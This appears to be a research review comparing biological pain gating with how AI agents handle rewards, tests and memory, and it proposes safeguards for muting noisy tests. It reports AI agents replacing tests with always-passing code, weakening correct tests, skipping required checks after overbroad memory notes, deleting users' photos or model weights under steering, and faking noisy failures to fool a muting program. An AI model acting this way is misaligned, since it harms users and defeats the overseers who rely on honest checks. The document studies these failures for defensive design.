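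Pain has been harder for models to report. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, compared activations for sentences about pain with those for sentences about fear, anger, bodily sensations and neutral events. They found a pattern associated with pain in all 25 open-weight models they tested. This pattern was stronger when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when a user described their own suffering.

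Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added this pattern to three models and asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials, but a simple classifier reading the models' activations distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After some extra training, the two smaller models correctly reported the state on every new task. The models contained this information but did not normally use it in their answers.

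Even when asked while the steering was still on, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used. "Pain" may also be a poor name for the pattern. When Ferrara asked steered models to complete the phrase "I feel", they often wrote words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but none of 160 completions mentioned physical pain.

### An agent whose reward includes its own pain

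Researchers can also build an agent that reads an internal state by design. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, put a simple learning agent on a seven-by-seven grid with food in one corner. Its reward was

reward = happiness − w × P(pain)

where w sets how much pain matters and P(pain) is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in pain. Happiness could depend on finding food, on whether an outcome was better than expected, and on how it compared with a target. The agent treated negative happiness as a sign of pain.

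In the "normal pain" version, the agent starts with a 22% estimate that it is in pain. One bad observation raises this to about 70%, and a harmless one afterwards lowers it to about 8%. In the "chronic pain" version, bad observations are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so they don't change its estimate, which stays at about 78%.

Like Singh and colleagues, Petrowski and Gašić searched through many reward functions and judged them by a separate measure, the number of steps the agent spent on the food. The food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life. When happiness depended only on food, the best agents without pain spent an average of 1,587 steps on it, compared with 3,102 for those with normal pain and 4,143 for those with chronic pain.

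These results don't require introspection, although Petrowski and Gašić attribute the improvement to it. If happiness depends only on food, it is never negative, so even the agent with normal pain never observes anything bad and its estimate soon settles at a constant. A fixed penalty on every step would have the same effect, and could help the agent explore by making familiar squares look worse than untried ones. When happiness also depended on expectations, normal pain carried information, but the best agents with chronic pain still spent more steps on the food (4,215 against 3,814).

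The best chronic-pain agent in the food-only version received a reward of about 0 when it was on the food and about −0.7 everywhere else, yet it found more food than the agents whose rewards were less negative.

### Removing a state or ending a conversation

Petrowski and Gašić's agents could not alter their pain directly. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) let the language model OLMo-2-32B alter an internal state directly. They steered the model with a pattern that separated passages about good states, such as contentment, from passages about bad ones, such as dread. They then gave it two tools, one that applied the steering to its next response at a strength it could choose and one that removed the steering. They did not tell the model what the steering did, so it could learn this only by observing its own output.

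Over eight rounds, the model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It removed positive steering on 4% to 5% of turns and random patterns on about 7%. It seldom gave itself positive steering. It did so at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

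The model could read the gloomy text it had produced, which may have prompted it to use the removal tool. In a separate experiment, Berg and Kaiser had models read descriptions of two places with meaningless names and steered them only while they processed the passages about one place. Later, with the steering off, models tended to choose that place if the steering had been positive and avoid it if it had been negative. The words were identical in every condition, so visible text could not explain the effect, which must have come from stored results of the models' earlier computations. The effect appeared clearly in five of seven models.

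Steering changed the models' own choices by about as much when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, so the result does not mean that the models remembered having a good or bad time. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly changed how good the place seemed.

It is also risky to infer from a button press that a model wants relief. Tagliabue and colleagues based a task on experiments in which animals give themselves painkillers. They first trained Qwen models not to deny having feelings, then steered them with the pain pattern. The models chose buttons that would delete a user's photographs or a model's weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They chose these buttons even when they got nothing in return. When a 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the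 time. Tagliabue and colleagues think the steering mostly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm.

Berg and Kaiser's results fit relief-seeking better, because the model removed negative steering more often when the steering was stronger. But they tested these tools on only one model. They also cite an experiment by Black and Bloom in which two other models could steer themselves. These models did not normally steer themselves during tasks, but sometimes did when a simulated user kept rejecting their work.

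In 2025, Anthropic let some deployed Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. This resembles moving away from something painful more than taking a painkiller, because it stops the input without directly changing the model's activations, weights or reward.

### When remembering pain protects a body

If an agent immediately forgets pain, the pain can protect the agent only while it lasts. Maass (2026) studied this in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* by simulating 2,000 floor layers' knees. Each knee wears at a different rate, which an agent can learn only by wearing the knee down. As in most deployments, the agent's basic rules stay fixed throughout its life, so it can adapt only through what it feels and remembers.

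Each year, the agent chooses how to divide its time among eight kinds of work. It picks the mix it expects to pay best without exceeding a limit on pain. It feels pain only from work it is doing, and it assumes that untried work is painless.

In a simpler, invented example, an agent does one kind of work each year and tolerates a pain level of 0.38. Heavy work yields 3 and causes pain of 0.6, medium work yields 2 and causes 0.5, and light work yields 1 and causes 0.1. An agent with a lasting memory tries heavy work, then medium, then light, and stays with light work. An agent that remembers only the previous year tries heavy work, then medium, and then goes back to heavy work because it has forgotten the pain that heavy work caused.

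In Maass's simulation, the average results were:

| Agent | Age at end of working life | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels no pain and works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but retains only the latest experience | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares its knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Feeling pain without lasting memory of it added one year to an agent's working life, and remembering it added another 3.4 years. The agent without lasting memory returned to heavy work 6.6 times in a working life, while the agent with memory never did. Compared with feeling no pain, feeling and remembering it lengthened 69% of working lives and shortened none, although 23% of the agents produced less over their careers.

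The agent that spared its knee from the start worked longest, but it had to know in advance which work was gentle on the knee. Training can supply some of this knowledge. When Maass trained agents across many simulated bodies, those that felt nothing worked until age 59.2 on average. Adding pain and memory extended their working lives by only about 0.65 years and slightly reduced their output.

A simulated care robot that lifted patients lasted 51 months without a pain-like signal and 323 months with one, but 289 months if it also remembered past signals. The robot did not need this memory because it could estimate the strain of every activity at once from its motors.

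In a simulated fleet, each machine had one kind of work it could not tolerate. The first incident revealed the danger, and the third destroyed the machine. Of the machines with both a pain-like signal and memory, 15% were destroyed, compared with 55% of those without the signal and 53% of those without memory. Maass argues that a pain-like signal is useful when an individual cannot predict a danger, can easily avoid it and would be badly harmed by ignoring it. Memory helps most when an agent can discover that work is harmful only by doing it.

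### Agents that write their own memories

Maass's agents recorded pain automatically, but many language agents write their own notes about past sessions, and these notes can be wrong or too general. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent carries such notes into a new task.

In one experiment, users asked agents to do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and told them to stop asking for confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notes that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", omitting that the request concerned a single chore. Suppose the agent should check first in nine out of ten later tasks. It would act wrongly in all nine if it followed this note, but would make no mistakes if the note had kept the original limit.

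Liang and colleagues then gave agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payments. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in less than 1% of trials. With notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the task type. When agents received the full record of the earlier session instead of notes, the rates ranged from 10% to 60%. The agents therefore generalised too far both when they wrote notes and when they acted on past experience.

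Memory also changed how agents judged work. In another experiment, some users had asked for kindness after a painful event, while others had complained that uncritical feedback had let them make mistakes. After writing notes about the first kind of user, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. After writing notes about the second kind, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An agent's memory could bias how it evaluates its own work in the same way, even if the agent never changes the evaluator's code.

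Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests also made several models more likely to weaken correct tests later, although Claude Fable 5 barely changed on the main benchmark. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models and designed the high-stakes tasks to reveal failures, so the rates do not measure how often deployed agents make these mistakes. But the agents made them even though nobody had attacked the agents and no reward encouraged them to change their notes or judgements.

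*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ways attackers can plant false or harmful memories in an agent, including through email. It also points out that when an agent reorganises its memory, it can lose information or change where that information appears to come from and what the agent may use it for.

Checking the notes for overly broad rules may not be enough to prevent this. A model judged 93% of Liang and colleagues' notes to be broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not consistently predict whether the agent later acted unsafely.

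## Which features of the biological gate carry over to AI agents

The pain relief a mouse gets from struggling to escape wears off after about half an hour, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded permission for a single chore in its notes as a standing rule.

Designers could try to copy such limits. The table lists rules based on five features of the biological gate. The rules cover three things an agent might affect: its reward channel, its evaluator (whatever is used to judge its work, such as a set of tests) and its memory.

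| Feature of the gate | Reward channel | Evaluator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to circumstances, not wishes | Only readings the agent cannot alter can reduce a penalty | Only results from machines the agent cannot reach can suspend a test | The agent's own notes do not count as evidence for a new permission |
| Suppresses signals temporarily | A reduced penalty returns to full strength at a set time | A suspended test returns at a deadline | A permission ends with the task it came from |
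| Spares some signals | Penalties for irreversible harm keep their full weight | Tests for security and lost data stay on | The agent cannot delete records of past accidents |
| Leaves damage detectable | The system stores the original reward beside the reduced one | Suspended tests keep running in the background | The full record of a session survives the agent's summary |
| Faces a slower test from outside | People later compare rewards with real results and retrain the agent | Engineers trace users' complaints back to suspended tests | Auditors trace mistakes back to the notes the agent had read |

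### Evidence, not wishes

The brain reduces pain in response to evidence about its circumstances, not because a person wants relief. By the same rule, an agent could report a problem with its feedback, but its preference for a higher score would not be a reason to change that feedback.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a strict version of this rule. It calls a process for learning a reward function "uninfluenceable" if the agent's actions can reveal facts about the right reward but cannot change them, which makes the process impossible to manipulate. The paper also mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has a reason to tell the user the password, after which a correct answer no longer shows that the user already knew it.

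The rule fails when an agent can easily create the circumstances that count as evidence. Hunger suppresses lasting pain, but a mouse would have to actually go hungry to get that relief. A coding agent could, with almost no harm to itself, run a heavy job on a test machine until the tests timed out, then cite the timeouts as proof that the tests were unreliable.

### Time limits

Songbirds gate their learning according to the situation. According to the magazine Asterisk, when a bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the song it is trying to copy. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as learned so far. An AI agent could similarly stop learning from an unreliable reward during an emergency and resume afterwards.

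A time limit doesn't help if the agent does something irreversible before the time is up. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that correcting an agent after it acts on a bad plan is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy itself to another computer. An agent with half an hour free of penalties might delete the code that applies them, whereas an animal can't use half an hour without pain to remove its pain nerves. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that uncertainty could partly solve this, because an agent that was unsure whether its reward was accurate would have reason to avoid irreversible actions in case it later found out it had been wrong.

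### Signals that nobody can mute

Hungry mice react less to lasting inflammation but still react normally to acute pain. Some bodily demands are even harder to override. As Gwern notes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by refusing to breathe. An AI agent's equivalent would be a short list of penalties, tests and records that no request could suspend.

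Designers have to write the list before they know everything that can go wrong. A test labelled "page layout" looks safe to mute, but on a medical website it might be the only test that would detect a missing drug warning.

### Damage that stays visible

Opioids can make pain less unpleasant without removing all the information it carries. An agent's designers can do something similar by running a muted test and recording its results, but not letting a failure stop the work.

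Byrnes's account of phobias shows why a separate record matters. He argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that the brain learns to predict its own bodily reactions, and that a prediction can itself trigger the reaction. If just thinking about a spider causes arousal, the arousal seems to confirm the prediction, and even thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not correct it. A program that learned which tests to mute could get stuck in the same way. Once it had muted a test, it would get no signal when that test caught a real fault, so it would have no evidence for unmuting it.

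The record stops being independent if designers also use it to punish the agent. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it arrives only when someone notices the lie. An agent punished for damage recorded in its log may therefore learn to keep damage from being recorded.

Byrnes wants some rewards to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it visibly does. He believes human compassion works this way, since people can feel bad about harm that nobody will ever discover. But he doesn't think rewarding thoughts is enough, because curiosity also depends on an agent's thoughts and, in his view, makes the problem worse. Another comment on *Reward Function Design* recommends *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, a proposal to change an agent's goals so that it has no incentive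 to fool its monitors. The commenter admits that the evidence for it comes from toy models.

### A slower test from outside

Natural selection keeps or removes a pain gate based on survival and reproduction, which the animal can't fake. AI researchers have built a similar arrangement. Gwern describes a DeepMind system from 2018 that learned to play capture the flag in the video game *Quake*. During each match, the agents learned from points for things like capturing flags. Between matches, a second process compared 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones. It also adjusted how much each agent's internal rewards counted. If an agent's internal rewards led it to collect points but lose matches, the second process would eventually replace it.

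An outside test helps only if its results change the next design. Gwern argues that bankruptcy has not made companies steadily better, because a successful company can't make reliable copies of itself. By contrast, engineers can copy a software correction to every agent at once, but a fault can spread just as easily. A test that works by letting agents fail is also useless if the first failure is catastrophic.

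### Muting a noisy test

Suppose a coding agent is repairing the search function of an online shop. One of its tests checks that the search page loads within two seconds. The test takes 20 minutes, and a slow network makes it fail at random one time in five. If the repair has ten steps and each must pass the test, the chance of finishing without a false alarm is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The agent could repeat the test whenever it failed, but it would spend about four hours waiting, so muting the test would save time.

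The agent should not be able to do this itself. *Reward Function Design* describes an agent that earns points for passing tests and gets them by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. To prevent this, the agent here can only send a request to a separate program, which decides routine cases and refers anything unusual to an engineer. The program does not use the agent's explanation. It runs 50 copies of the test at once, on machines the agent can't reach, using the code as it was before the repair began.

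| Result on the old code | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passes | The repair has broken something | Refuse |
| 50 failures | The test detects a real fault, perhaps the one the agent is supposed to fix | Refuse |
| 40 passes, 10 failures | Identical code gives different results, so the test is noisy | Mute |

The mute ends after three hours or when the agent submits its repair, whichever comes first, and only an engineer can extend it. The test keeps running in the meantime. A log that the agent can't edit stores the request, the 50 results, every later result and the version of the code that produced it. The agent may write in its notes that it has permission to work without this test until three o'clock, but not that the test is unreliable and can be ignored.

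Some tests are never eligible for muting, however noisy they are. These include tests for payments, lost customer data and who can open an account, and any test of the muting program itself. The agent also can't mute a test that detects the fault it was asked to repair.

When the agent submits its work, the program runs the test another 50 times on the new code. If the test still fails 20% of the time by chance, fewer than 1% of such batches will have 18 or more failures, so 18 is a reasonable threshold for calling an engineer. But a repair that doubled the failure rate to 40% would still produce fewer than 18 failures about a quarter of the time, and the check would miss it. Customers would then notice slow searches before the engineers did, and the engineers would have to trace the complaints back to the log.

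### How false evidence could open the gate

A muting program could respond to false evidence much as the brain responds to a placebo. Suppose the shop's engineers replace the 50 test runs with a model trained on past requests. Most requests that cited a slow network were justified, so the model learns to approve them. Then a repair introduces a fault that slows the search page, but the agent mistakenly attributes the slowdown to the network, so the model approves the mute.

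The alarms stop and the agent records a success, but the page is as slow as before. Similarly, the patients in the German back-pain trial reported less pain, but their spines were no more mobile. If nobody checks the decision, it also becomes another example of a justified request, so the model will approve the next one more readily.

Nobody lied in this case. A dishonest agent could fool even the original program by overloading the machines that run the old code, because the test would then fail at random there too. Keeping those machines out of the agent's reach prevents this trick, but a more capable agent might persuade an engineer to give it access. The deadline and the final 50 runs limit the harm in both cases, as long as the final runs use machines the agent has not affected.

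### Where the comparison breaks down

Evolution favoured reproduction over the animal's own good, and it produced pain that lasts for years after it has stopped being useful and a reward system that drugs can take over. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone so that the drugs stop being rewarding. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to agree with their plans. The biological gate is a poor safety standard for AI agents, because some people need medicine to correct it. Taking naltrexone is sensible for the patient, but Byrnes notes that a programmer would worry if an AI agent edited its own reward function, because it would be harder to predict what the agent would try to do.

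Engineers have an advantage over evolution, which could correct a bad gate only through the deaths or lost offspring of the animals that had it. Engineers can inspect a gate, test it on copies of an agent and retrain the agent before anyone gets hurt.

Brains evolved in animals that could not study their own gate and rewrite it. Byrnes notes that modifying AI code is much easier than brain surgery. An agent with access to its own code could reduce how much it learns from feedback, or build a way to inspect each change to its desires and undo the ones it dislikes. Like Omohundro, Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their goals by default, but he doesn't think this is certain, because people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older.

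### No control or limited control?

Everitt and colleagues give the main argument against letting agents control their feedback at all. In their analysis, an agent has a reason to cause an event if it can and if the event would increase the reward it observes. They look for designs in which tampering never meets both conditions, since these should remain safe however capable the agent becomes. Limited control loses that advantage, because a gate that responds to evidence is safe only while the agent can't produce convincing false evidence. Brand's experience with Charles, who disconnected the warning device when it got in his way, is another reason for caution.

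But complete separation may be impossible. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He controls what his brain's reward system reinforces by choosing what to try, without interfering with the system itself. Any agent that understands its own training and chooses its own actions could do the same. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Whether it is good for the programmer depends on whether the agent's existing desires are worth protecting.

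One practical argument for limited control over feedback is that noisy feedback can interrupt good work or teach the wrong lesson. In 2025 Byrnes made a more ambitious argument for sometimes blocking feedback. Byrnes argued that the longer an agent learns from a reward function, the more closely its desires fit that function, including the function's mistakes. An agent rewarded for human approval might eventually learn to force people to approve. The programmers or the agent could prevent this by pausing some of the learning.

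He has since become less confident in this idea. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes a dilemma about labels such as "honest" and "dishonest" that shape what an agent wants. If the agent keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people intended, but if it stops, the old labels will gradually lose their meaning as the world and the agent's understanding of it change. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable but leans towards continued learning, as people do. He also thinks he overstated the benefits of pausing, which by itself leads to phobias and excessive caution and does not make an agent kind.

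This weakens the case for blocking feedback permanently, but it is only a weak objection to muting one test for three hours. The shop's engineers can also remove most of the agent's incentive to abuse the mute by counting every test in full at the end. Suppose the agent's reward is the share of tests it passes, and it fails 5 out of 100. If muted tests don't count, muting those five raises its score from 95% to 100%. If they do count, muting them gains nothing, so the agent has a reason to ask for a mute only when one would help it do the work. An injured animal is already in this position, because suppressing pain lets it run but the damage still reduces its fitness.

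Both this arrangement and the stricter policy of giving agents no control over their feedback depend on a final score that the agent can't alter. An agent that can forge its final results already controls its feedback.
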